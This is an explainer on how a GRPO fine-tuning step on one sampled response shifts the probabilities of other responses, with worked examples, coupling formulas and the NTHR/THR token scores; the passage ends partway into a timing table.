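# How Training on One Response Changes the Probability of Others in Policy-Gradient Fine-Tuning of Language Models

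## Policy-gradient training and its side effects on other responses

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on text it has generated itself. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers first applied the method to chatbots, scoring responses by how well they matched human preferences. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a later phase in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer to a problem is correct, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1.

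Training on scored responses also affects responses that received no score, because a language model uses the same parameters for every response. A step that makes one response less probable also shifts the probability of others, including some that the training was supposed to favour. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure these shifts and identify which tokens cause them. Most of their experiments use the GRPO algorithm to train small open models on mathematics problems, and it is unclear how far the numbers apply to larger models or other tasks.

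### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is a prefix, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. For each token in its vocabulary, the model outputs the probability that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For "all" that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44; the other three words get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to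 the prefix and repeats.

The scores come from two parts of the model. The bulk of the network converts the prefix into a vector, the hidden state. The output layer, also known as the unembedding matrix, holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the hidden state. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* as

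$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{softmax}\left(W h_{x,\,y_{<k}}\right)_{y_k}$$

Here *W* is the output layer, *h* is the hidden state for the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens, and the subscript on the softmax selects the probability of the token that came next. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters of the network and the output layer.

In the toy case, after "all" is added to the prefix, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products shrink quickly towards zero as the continuation gets longer, so people usually work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. Here, −0.82 for "all" and −0.26 for "the" add up to −1.08.

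Side effects too small to notice on any one token can add up to a large change in the probability of a long response. If a training step lowers the log-probability of each token in a 500-token response by 0.01, the log-probability of the whole response falls by 5, which makes it about 150 times less probable. A solution to a school-level word problem is roughly 500 tokens long, and Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

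### The policy-gradient step and GRPO

In reinforcement learning the model is the "policy", the rule that picks the next action, and here the actions are tokens. For any token and prefix one can compute the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a policy-gradient step as that direction multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. For one response,

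$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, A \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where η is the step size and *A* is the weight on the response. A positive weight makes its tokens more probable and a negative weight makes them less probable.

The simplest choice for *A* is the reward itself. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, incorrect responses contribute nothing to the update. But the estimate of the best direction then varies a lot from one sample to the next. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces this variation without changing the average direction of the update, and the resulting weight is called the advantage. The baseline also gives incorrect responses a negative weight, so the algorithm lowers the probability of their tokens.

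PPO, an older algorithm, estimates its baseline with a second network about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response gets that same advantage.

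Take a group of 8 responses of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Two times 1.73 and six times −0.58 cancel, as they must. The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
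|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A single response therefore receives the heaviest penalty when it is the only incorrect one of the 8. If all 8 responses are correct, or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the general theory of policy gradients and identifies its main weakness as the single advantage value shared by all tokens in a response. This value distinguishes good responses from bad ones, but it gives the preamble and filler in a response the same credit or blame as the decisive step.

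Variants change the weights slightly. Dr. GRPO, for example, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the group with 2 correct responses, each correct response gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. Variants also average over tokens differently. Shao and colleagues divide each response's contribution by its own length, so each token of a long response gets less weight. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in long and short responses count equally. The advantages then still sum to zero across responses, but the token weights may not. If the incorrect responses are longer, the negative weights add up to more than the positive ones.

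The full GRPO objective also includes clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its probability has moved past a set limit in the intended direction. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Most analyses of side effects ignore both clipping and the KL penalty. Ignoring clipping makes no difference for the first step on a fresh batch, because no probability has moved yet. Lambert reports that one to four steps per batch is common, and ignoring clipping is an approximation for any steps after the first. Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty, so analyses that omit it match how those models are trained.

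### How a step on one response reaches another

Some of the change in other tokens' probabilities occurs because the probabilities at a given prefix must sum to one. If a step cuts "all" from 0.44 to 0.34, the probabilities of "the", "your" and "that" rise by a total of 0.10. This would happen even in a model that kept a separate table of scores for every prefix, but in such a model a step at one prefix would not change the probabilities at any other.

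A language model uses the same network to compute every hidden state and the same output layer to turn those states into scores. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the word "prime" at one point in an incorrect response, partly by changing the row for "prime" in the output layer. The score of "prime" then changes at other prefixes too, and tends to fall most where the hidden state resembles the one at the penalized position. A correct response to the same prompt is likely to contain many such places. To first order, the size of the effect depends on the inner product of the penalized token's gradient and the affected token's gradient, which is called their coupling.

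The question is how a training step on one token changes the probability of a token in another response. For GRPO, the other response of interest is usually a correct one. Ren (2025) asks which groups of tokens strengthen the model's confidence in correct responses and which impede it (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*).

An example from Deng and colleagues shows why these side effects matter. The task is to count the numbers below 30 that are both odd and prime, and the answer is 9. In one incorrect response, the model correctly lists the ten primes below 30 and starts to intersect them with the odd numbers, which is the right method. But its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so the intersection omits 29. The model then correctly counts the eight remaining numbers and answers 8.

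The checker gives this response a reward of 0. If 2 of the 8 responses in the group were correct, each token of the flawed one carries a weight of −0.58. That weight applies to the tokens where the response leaves out 29, but also to the correct list of primes and the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which a correct solution needs too. Another response marked incorrect reached the right answer with entirely correct mathematics, but it got no reward, and so was penalized, because it stated the answer in the wrong format.

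Training on such a group can raise the probability of the correct responses only slightly, or even lower it. Deng and colleagues call this "lazy likelihood displacement", adapting Razin and colleagues' term "likelihood displacement", which describes a similar fall in probability during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Training needs this transfer to generalise from a handful of samples, so it is not a defect that a better algorithm could remove. Without it, raising the probability of one correct solution would do nothing for another phrased slightly differently. The difficulty is that penalties transfer in the same way, so lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of similar ones.

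The effect is substantial. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the log-probability of every token before and after individual GRPO steps, and found that nearly half of the tokens moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage.

### Influence on other responses, on the answer and on the reward

"Influence" here means an effect that passes through a change in the parameters. The algorithm takes a step on token *k*, and the probability of token *j* in some other response goes up or down as a result. Training-data attribution uses the same idea, but it starts with a behaviour of the trained model and looks for the training examples that caused it. Its standard tools, including influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, were developed for supervised learning on fixed datasets. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026),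 these tools are largely untested for locating the source of a behaviour in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating its own training data.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses "influence" differently, to mean a token's effect on the final answer of the response that contains it. The method replaces the token with a meaningless placeholder, runs the model again and compares its probabilities for the final answer with the original ones. A large difference marks the token as pivotal. The measurement does not update the model's parameters or involve any other response.

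In the prime-number response, these two quantities could easily differ. The point where 29 should have appeared matters a great deal to the answer. Blanking out one occurrence of "intersection" would probably leave the answer at 8, yet penalizing that same word may well make the correct solutions less probable.

A token's contribution to the reward is yet another quantity, which researchers study under the name credit assignment. Zhang defines it as the expected reward with the token in place minus the expected reward with an alternative token at the same point, with the response continued by the same procedure in both cases. Estimating this for every token of a long response takes a lot of computation, and a checker that returns only 0 or 1 provides no gradient that could reduce it. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for tracking the answer instead.

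When a neural network computes the reward, the reward's gradient is available. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use this gradient to estimate whether making a sampled token more probable would raise or lower the reward, and weight the tokens of each response accordingly.

Their method is the easiest of these to confuse with a measure of influence between responses, because it considers the direction of the GRPO update. But the calculation assumes that the scores at each position can change independently of the scores at all other positions. With this assumption, the estimate requires little compute, but it excludes any effect of one response's tokens on another's.

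## Theory: how an update on one token changes the probability of another

The theory of these side effects began with supervised training. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied how a single gradient step on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For example, a step that trains a network to label a handwritten 4 as "4" also slightly raises the probability that it labels a handwritten 9 as "4", because the two digits look alike.

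### One training example's effect on another

Suppose the model takes a step on an input *u* with a known target, and the question is what happens to its predictions on another input *o*. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log-probabilities as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The left side is a column of *V* changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

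$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at *u*. In ordinary supervised training, it equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere, so it shrinks to zero as the target's predicted probability approaches 1.

$\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a *V* × *V* matrix of inner products between the parameter gradient of each logit at *o* and that of each logit at *u*. It converts the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at *u* into logit changes at *o*. It is close to zero if the logits at the two inputs depend on the parameters in unrelated ways.

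The term $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes at *o* from each change (it is unrelated to the advantage). Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit would not change any probability.

A response contains many tokens, so the expression applies at every position and the effects add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the framework to study models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complication by analysing only the first token of each response. Ren and Sutherland used the full version to form a hypothesis about why fine-tuning strengthens some kinds of hallucination. After training on the answer to question B, a model may use phrases or facts from that answer when it responds to question A.

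### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland also applied the framework to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For the rejected response, the step goes up the slope of the loss instead of down. They found that these upward steps have a side effect, which they named the squeezing effect, even at the penalized prefix.

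In this example, a prefix has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a training step penalizes the third. The step changes only the output layer, so the hidden state stays fixed. The third logit falls in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the other two rise in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. After normalization, the three log-probabilities change in proportion to +0.24, −0.06 and −1.26. The second token becomes less probable even though the step did not target it, and the first token gains all the probability that the other two lose.

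In general, when a small step penalizes token *k*, another token *i* gains probability if $p_i + p_k$ is larger than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, and loses probability if it is smaller. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.46, so the token with probability 0.6 gains (0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7) and the token with probability 0.3 loses (0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4). The most probable of the other tokens always gains. The rest are more likely to lose if the penalized token was already improbable or if the distribution is sharply peaked, which makes the sum of squares large.

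The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ carries this distortion to other prefixes. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses this transfer to explain likelihood displacement after long DPO training on a fixed dataset. Each rejected response has only a small effect on a preferred response to another prompt, but all of them push probability towards tokens that were already likely, and the effects accumulate.

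To find out where the probability went, Ren built a sequence from the model's most probable token at each position. The probability of this sequence rose during DPO, while that of nearly every other response fell, including random ones that were not in the training data. Ren also tried training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO. Claude preferred them 47% and 60% of the time.

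The squeezing effect should be weaker in GRPO because GRPO penalizes responses that the model has just sampled, and most tokens in those responses were fairly probable. GRPO also rewards some responses in the same step. If a step raises one token and lowers another equally strongly at the same prefix, the squeezing cancels exactly. But after two responses diverge, their prefixes no longer match, so the cancellation is incomplete.

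Ren illustrated this with a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one, using 16 tokens. Rewards alone flattened the model's distributions, while pairing them with equally strong penalties made the distributions more peaked. The effect can therefore persist when rewards accompany penalties, but the simulation used random training sequences and fixed feature vectors, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect's size in GRPO.

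### The first-order formula for GRPO

To extend the framework to GRPO, Ren asks a narrower question. Instead of following all *V* probabilities at a position, the thesis follows only the probability of the token that the model actually sampled there. Cheng and colleagues derive the same result in a more compact notation. Number all the tokens in the batch from 1 to *N*, whichever response they belong to, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token *j* with respect to all the model's parameters. A GRPO step moves the parameters by

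$$\theta' - \theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k\, g_k$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of the response that contains token *k*. For a small step, the log-probability of token *j* changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement. That is η/*N* times a sum over all tokens *k*, in which each advantage $A_k$ multiplies the coupling of *k* with *j*. With the entry for *j* itself written separately, the result is

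$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\,A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k\neq j} A_k\, \langle g_k, g_j\rangle$$

The first term, the self term, is the token's effect on itself. A squared length cannot be negative, so this term always pushes the token's probability in the direction of its advantage. The second term, the cross term, is the combined effect of all the other tokens. When a token's probability moves against its advantage, as happened for nearly half the tokens in Cheng and colleagues' measurements, the cross term must, to first order, have outweighed the self term. In a group of 8 responses of 500 tokens each, 3,999 other tokens act on every token, so their combined effect can match the self term even if the average contribution is about 4,000 times smaller.

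Coupling is symmetric, so with equal advantages, a step on *k* moves *j* exactly as much as a step on *j* moves *k*. Penalizing an incorrect response can lower or raise the probability of a token in a correct response. Positively coupled tokens in the incorrect response lower it, and negatively coupled tokens raise it.

### The output-layer approximation

Computing the coupling between two tokens exactly requires a gradient for each token, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Deng et al. and Cheng et al. therefore keep only the part of the gradient for the output layer *W*, and this part has a simple formula.

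The logits at a position are *Wh*, where *h* is the hidden state. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits is the prediction error *r*, the vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere minus the predicted probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to *W* is the outer product $r h^\top$, a matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of *r* and an entry of *h*. The inner product of two such matrices splits into two ordinary inner products:

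$$\langle g_j, g_k\rangle \approx \langle r_j h_j^\top,\, r_k h_k^\top\rangle = \langle h_j, h_k\rangle\,\langle r_j, r_k\rangle$$

The first factor compares the contexts of the two tokens and the second compares the model's errors on them. Cheng and colleagues found that the first is positive for most pairs of tokens, so the sign of the coupling usually comes from the second. Write $o_j$ for the sampled token at position *j* and $\pi_j$ for the predicted probabilities there. The second factor is then

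$$\langle r_j, r_k\rangle = \mathbb{1}[o_j = o_k] - \pi_j(o_k) - \pi_k(o_j) + \sum_v \pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v)$$

where the first term is 1 if the two sampled tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

If both positions have the same token *o*, the expression becomes

$$\langle r_j, r_k\rangle = (1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o)) + \sum_{v\neq o}\pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v)$$

Cheng and colleagues give only the product on the left and omit the sum, which measures how much the two predictions overlap on all the other tokens. Their formula is therefore inexact, but the sum is never negative or larger than the product, so the true value is between one and two times theirs.

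Their main conclusion therefore still holds: two occurrences of a token affect each other strongly only if the model was unsure of the token in both places. If the model gave "prime" a probability of 0.99 at each position, the factor is at most 0.0002. If both probabilities are 0.5, the factor is between 0.25 and 0.5.

For two different tokens, Cheng and colleagues expect the factor to be small, because each position usually gives little probability to the other's token and the two predictions overlap little. This is reasonable for positions in unrelated parts of two responses, but not for identical or very similar prefixes, where the two tokens compete for the same probability. The factor there is usually negative, so penalizing one token raises the other. The squeezing effect is the exception. In the three-token example, the factor for the second and third tokens is −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.46 =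 +0.06, so penalizing the third also lowers the second.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a correct and an incorrect response share a prefix, after which the model has only two possible next tokens, *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. Let the squared norm of the hidden state be 1, and leave out the factor 1/*N*. The correct response continues with *a*. The incorrect response has an advantage of −0.58, as in a group with 2 correct responses out of 8.

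| Next token in the incorrect response | Its prediction error (*a*, *b*) | Coupling with *a* | Change in log *p*(*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.32 | −0.19η |
| *b* | (−0.6, 0.6) | −0.48 | +0.28η |

The prediction error for *a* in the correct response is also (0.4, −0.4). Its inner product with the error for the penalized *a* is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and with the error for *b* it is −0.24 − 0.24 = −0.48. Penalizing *a* therefore lowers the probability of *a* in the correct response, and penalizing *b* raises it. With a step size of 0.1, *p*(*a*) moves from 0.600 to about 0.589 when *a* is penalized and to about 0.617 when *b* is. Cheng and colleagues' shortened formula would give 0.16 for the pair of *a*s, half the true value, because the two predictions overlap completely when there is only one alternative token.

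Now suppose all 8 responses in the group share this prefix, and both correct ones, with an advantage of +1.73 each, choose *a*. If all six incorrect responses also choose *a*, the rewards and penalties cancel and the probability of *a* doesn't change. If three of the incorrect responses choose *a* and three choose *b*, the two rewards contribute +1.11η to log *p*(*a*), the penalties on *a* contribute −0.55η, and the penalties on *b* contribute +0.83η. The total is +1.39η, compared with +1.11η from positive-only training.

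Training on incorrect responses therefore helps where their next token differs from that of the correct responses after a matching prefix, and hurts where the token is the same. The nearly correct solutions described earlier share many tokens with correct responses.

### The theorem on lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues define lazy likelihood displacement for a correct response $y^+$ to a prompt *x* as the case where

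$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x) + \epsilon$$

for a small constant ε that is zero or positive. With ε = 0, the definition covers only responses that became less probable. A positive ε also takes in those that gained almost nothing.

Their theorem concerns the rate at which GRPO changes the log-probability of one correct response, on the assumption of infinitely small steps. It has four terms:

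$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x) = \text{I} - \text{II} + \text{III} + \text{IV}$$

Write $c(k,m) = \langle h_k,h_m\rangle\langle r_k,r_m\rangle$ for the output-layer coupling. The first two terms are

$$\text{I} = p^+\sum_{k\in y_i^+}\ \sum_{m\in\text{correct}} c(k,m), \qquad \text{II} = p^-\sum_{k\in y_i^+}\ \sum_{m\in\text{incorrect}} c(k,m)$$

In each term, *k* runs over the tokens of the response in question. In term I, *m* runs over every token of every correct response in the group, and in term II, it runs over every token of every incorrect response. The group weights $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the absolute values of the GRPO advantages.

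Terms III and IV come from changes in the hidden states. The proof treats each hidden state as a set of numbers that training can adjust directly, and raising a token's probability this way means moving the hidden state towards that token's row of the output layer. Term III covers the first position, where all responses share one hidden state because they share the prompt. It compares the output-layer rows of the first tokens in correct and incorrect responses. Term IV covers the later positions of the correct response and is the sum

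$$\text{IV} = p^+\sum_{k\geq 2}\lVert W^\top r_k\rVert^2$$

The paper omits the factor $p^+$ from this term, although the derivation requires it. The term is never negative with or without this factor, so it always favours the correct response.

The theorem leaves out III and IV and concludes that the change in the correct response's probability has a "smaller magnitude" when II − I is larger. This wording is inexact, because as II − I grows, the gain shrinks and can fall below zero, after which its magnitude grows again. *Token Hidden Reward*, a follow-up by Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), states more exactly that the change decreases.

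Deng and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for concentrating on I and II. Hidden states reflect all the parameters outside the output layer, and they vary with the words of each response, which span a broader space than the rows of the output layer. Deng and colleagues also report that II − I identified the prompts with the smallest gains much better than chance in single-update experiments. Neither theoretical reason limits the size of III and IV, so a large II − I makes a response a candidate for displacement but does not prove that its probability will fall.

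### Scores for single tokens: NTHR and THR

Term II is a sum over the tokens of the incorrect responses, so it can be split into a contribution from each. Deng and colleagues call the contribution of a single token *m*, added up over all the correct responses, its Negative Token Hidden Reward:

$$\text{NTHR}_m = \sum_{i}\sum_{k\in y_i^+} c(k,m)$$

Penalizing a token with a positive NTHR lowers the probability of the correct responses taken together, while penalizing one with a negative NTHR raises it. NTHR is the output-layer version of the cross term, restricted to the effects of incorrect responses on correct ones.

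*Token Hidden Reward* extends the score to tokens of correct responses. Its THR is

$$\text{THR}_m = \sigma_m \sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i^+|}\sum_{k\in y_i^+} c(k,m)$$

where $\sigma_m$ is +1 if token *m* belongs to a correct response and −1 if it belongs to an incorrect one. A positive THR now means that GRPO's step on the token makes the correct responses more probable, whichever kind of response it came from. For a token of an incorrect response, THR and NTHR have opposite signs. THR also divides by the length of each correct response, so that long ones do not dominate the score.

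The paper presents THR as a token's contribution to the change in likelihood, but its formula omits the group weights $p^+$ and $p^-$ that appear in the theorem. This doesn't affect comparisons between two tokens from incorrect responses to the same prompt, because they share a weight.

The weight does matter when comparing a token from a correct response with one from an incorrect response. If 1 of 8 responses is correct, the weights are 2.65 for the correct response and 0.38 for each incorrect one. A token with a THR of +1 in the correct response contributes +2.65 to the change, while a token with a THR of −3 in an incorrect response contributes only −1.13. Ranking these two tokens by the size of their THR therefore puts them in the wrong order. The weights are equal only if half the responses in the group are correct.

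### How well the assumptions hold

The proof's strongest assumption, known as unconstrained features, is that every prefix has its own freely adjustable hidden state, independent of all the others. Under this assumption, a step at one prefix can affect a different prefix only through the output layer. In a real model, prefixes share a network, so a step at one prefix can also change the hidden states of others. Deng and colleagues correctly note that hidden states reflect all the network's parameters, but their formula uses only the current hidden states, so it omits how a step on one token moves the hidden states of another response.

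The proof also assumes that all responses to a prompt start with different tokens, which Deng and colleagues call a mild assumption. Real responses often start with the same tokens. In the paper's example about prime numbers, both the correct and the incorrect response open with "To determine". At each prefix they share, the hidden-state effect should take the form of term III, where correct and incorrect responses have opposing effects. If all the responses also continue with the same token, these effects cancel and the contribution is zero, but term IV counts it as positive, so the theorem overstates the effects that protect the correct response.

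The restriction to small steps is easier to defend. Tomihari (2026) argues in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that the second-order remainder is negligible in practice, because developers use small learning rates and often limit the length of the gradient. Deng and colleagues trained with learning rates of 0.0000005 and 0.000001. But the formula describes only one step. Training changes the hidden states and predictions, and therefore the couplings, so scores computed at the start of a run gradually become outdated.

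The proof also leaves out clipping, a simplification that is exact only for the first update on each batch. Deng and colleagues made two updates per batch when training their smallest model and four when training the larger ones.

All the formulas above assume that the parameters move along the gradient, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately. Cheng and colleagues show that Adam's first step is nearly the same size for every parameter and depends only on the sign of its gradient. That gradient is a sum over tokens, and its sign can't generally be found by adding the signs of the tokens' gradients, so the effect of the step no longer splits into separate contributions from each token. The researchers switched to plain gradient descent for the experiments that measured the effects of particular tokens.

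### What the output-layer approximation leaves out

Tomihari's analysis addresses the missing route through the network directly. He divides the neural tangent kernel into two parts, which he calls the representation component and the gradient component. Applied to the coupling of two sampled tokens, the division is

$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle = \langle h_j,h_k\rangle\langle r_j,r_k\rangle + \langle J_j^\top W^\top r_j,\ J_k^\top W^\top r_k\rangle$$

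where $J_j$ is the derivative of the hidden state at position *j* with respect to all the parameters outside the output layer. The first part is exactly the output-layer approximation. The second compares how the two tokens would change the rest of the network. If the output layer has its own parameters, the sum of the two parts is the full coupling.

Tomihari argues that the representation part distinguishes poorly between texts, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. He measured the cosine similarity of hidden states from different samples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The mean was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B (minimum 0.25) and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B (minimum 0.04).

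He then proves that if the inner products of hidden states are never negative, a rewarded token gets the largest boost of any token at every other prefix. This happens because the prediction error is positive only at the sampled token. Multiplying the error by a positive similarity keeps that token's entry the largest, and the normalisation by $\mathcal{A}$ shifts all entries equally. Rewarding "therefore" in one solution thus boosts it more than any other word at every other prefix, although the boost is small where the hidden states have little similarity.

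Tomihari uses this result to explain the common observation that reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their outputs less varied. The model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, and rewarding them raises that probability further. This argument is incomplete because likely tokens get more frequent boosts, but each boost is smaller. In the two-token example, suppose that every sampled token receives a reward of 1. The model samples *a* with probability 0.6, which raises log *p*(*a*) by 0.32η, and *b* with probability 0.4, which lowers it by 0.48η. The average change is 0.192η − 0.192η, or zero. For confidence to rise on average, the likely tokens must also receive higher rewards than the others, or chance must favour some tokens in a finite sample.

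Confidence did rise in Tomihari's experiments, which used general instructions and a reward model with graded scores, whereas most work on this subject uses mathematics problems with a checker. He trained Pythia-2.8B first on example answers and then with GRPO. During GRPO training, the entropy of the first token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell steadily, and sampled responses became more alike in meaning and style. In a separate comparison, average entropy was 1.52 with one epoch of training on high-reward data and 2.44 with one epoch on low-reward data. This fits the idea that confidence rises because likely responses earn high rewards. However, none of these measurements separates the representation part from the gradient part.

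If the representation part pushes the same token everywhere, it can do little to teach a model that a word is right in one context and wrong in another. Tomihari concludes that effective learning depends on the gradient part, which the output-layer approximation omits. As evidence, he reports that the output layer reaches its final values earlier in training than the other layers. He takes this to mean that training quickly shapes the gradient part, whose formula contains *W*. But the output layer's early convergence is equally consistent with a large role for the representation part.

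In a second, more direct experiment, Tomihari first trained only the output layer, with the rest of the network frozen, and then trained all the parameters as usual. Only the representation part can have an effect in the first stage, and the reward barely improved. In the second stage, the reward rose faster than in ordinary GRPO training, with the largest gain in the first epoch.

Tomihari ruled out two explanations for the faster rise that researchers had proposed when studying a similar procedure in supervised training. The hidden states moved about as much as in ordinary GRPO, and the overall size of the output layer hardly changed. The output-layer rows that changed most in the first stage belonged to tokens that mark document structure, such as the end-of-text marker, the line break and "Supplementary". In ordinary GRPO, the rows that changed most included those for words such as "bringing"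 and "Conduct". Tomihari infers that the altered rows improved the gradient part, but he did not measure that part to check.

The first stage is good evidence that the representation part achieves little by itself, at least in this model and task. This part may still matter for side effects, because a change that depends little on context may contribute nothing to the reward and still lower the probability of correct responses that share a word with a penalized one. NTHR and THR can measure that change, but they cannot detect when the gradient part reinforces or reverses it. Such reversals may be common. When Cheng and colleagues compared updating the output layer alone with updating all the parameters, only about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction under both.

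## Computing influence scores at low cost

The direct way to score tokens is to compute a gradient for each one and take the inner product of every pair. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a group of 8 responses of 500 tokens each, ordinary training computes gradients with 8 backward passes, one per response. Computing a gradient for each token would take 4,000 passes. Each gradient fills about 3 gigabytes, so storing all of them would take 12 terabytes. If 2 of the responses are correct, comparing their 1,000 tokens with the 3,000 tokens of the incorrect responses would take 3 million inner products of 1.5 billion multiplications each. In Deng and colleagues' larger runs, a training step covers 256 such groups.

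The cheaper methods leave out most of the gradient, compress it, or find the inner products without building it.

### The NTHR algorithm

NTHR uses only the output layer's share of the coupling, so it needs no backward pass. It requires each token's hidden state *h* and prediction error *r*, which can both be obtained from values GRPO already computes. Before each update, GRPO runs the model over the finished responses to record their "old" probabilities, which clipping later compares with the new ones. Deng and colleagues save the hidden states during this pass.

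They then add up the outer products of *r* and *h* over all tokens of the correct responses, and score each token *m* of an incorrect response against the total:

$$M=\sum_i\sum_{k\in y_i^+} r_k h_k^\top, \qquad \mathrm{NTHR}_m = r_m^\top M\, h_m$$

This gives exactly the sum of couplings that defines NTHR, because each term of *M* contributes one product of error similarity and hidden-state similarity. For THR, one divides each correct response's share of *M* by that response's length and gives the scores the appropriate sign.

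With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and hidden states of width 1,536, *M* has 230 million entries. Most are close to zero, since the model gives almost all its probability to a few tokens. Deng and colleagues therefore keep only the rows for tokens that occur in the group's responses. With about 1,000 distinct tokens, *M* shrinks to 1.5 million entries, which cuts memory and arithmetic by a factor of 150. The example group then requires about 6 billion multiplications instead of 920 billion.

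The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. Three of the four terms in the error similarity involve only sampled tokens, which the smaller vocabulary always includes. The fourth, the overlap between the two predictions, omits the tokens that occur in no response. If those tokens have a total probability of 5% at each of two positions, the omitted overlap is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Summing first saves much work only when responses are long. In the example group, computing all 3 million pairs separately from *r* and *h* would take 7.6 billion multiplications, not much more than the 6 billion with *M*. If responses had 3,400 tokens and the same 1,000 distinct tokens, computing the pairs separately would take about eight times as many multiplications as using *M*. Summing also loses some detail, since a token that hurts one correct response and helps another can score near zero. *M*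 covers only one prompt, so NTHR ignores effects on correct responses to other prompts in the batch.

Deng and colleagues timed the parts of a training step for both scores. The figures are averages in seconds:

| Score | Model and training data | Scoring | Generating responses | Whole step | Scoring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
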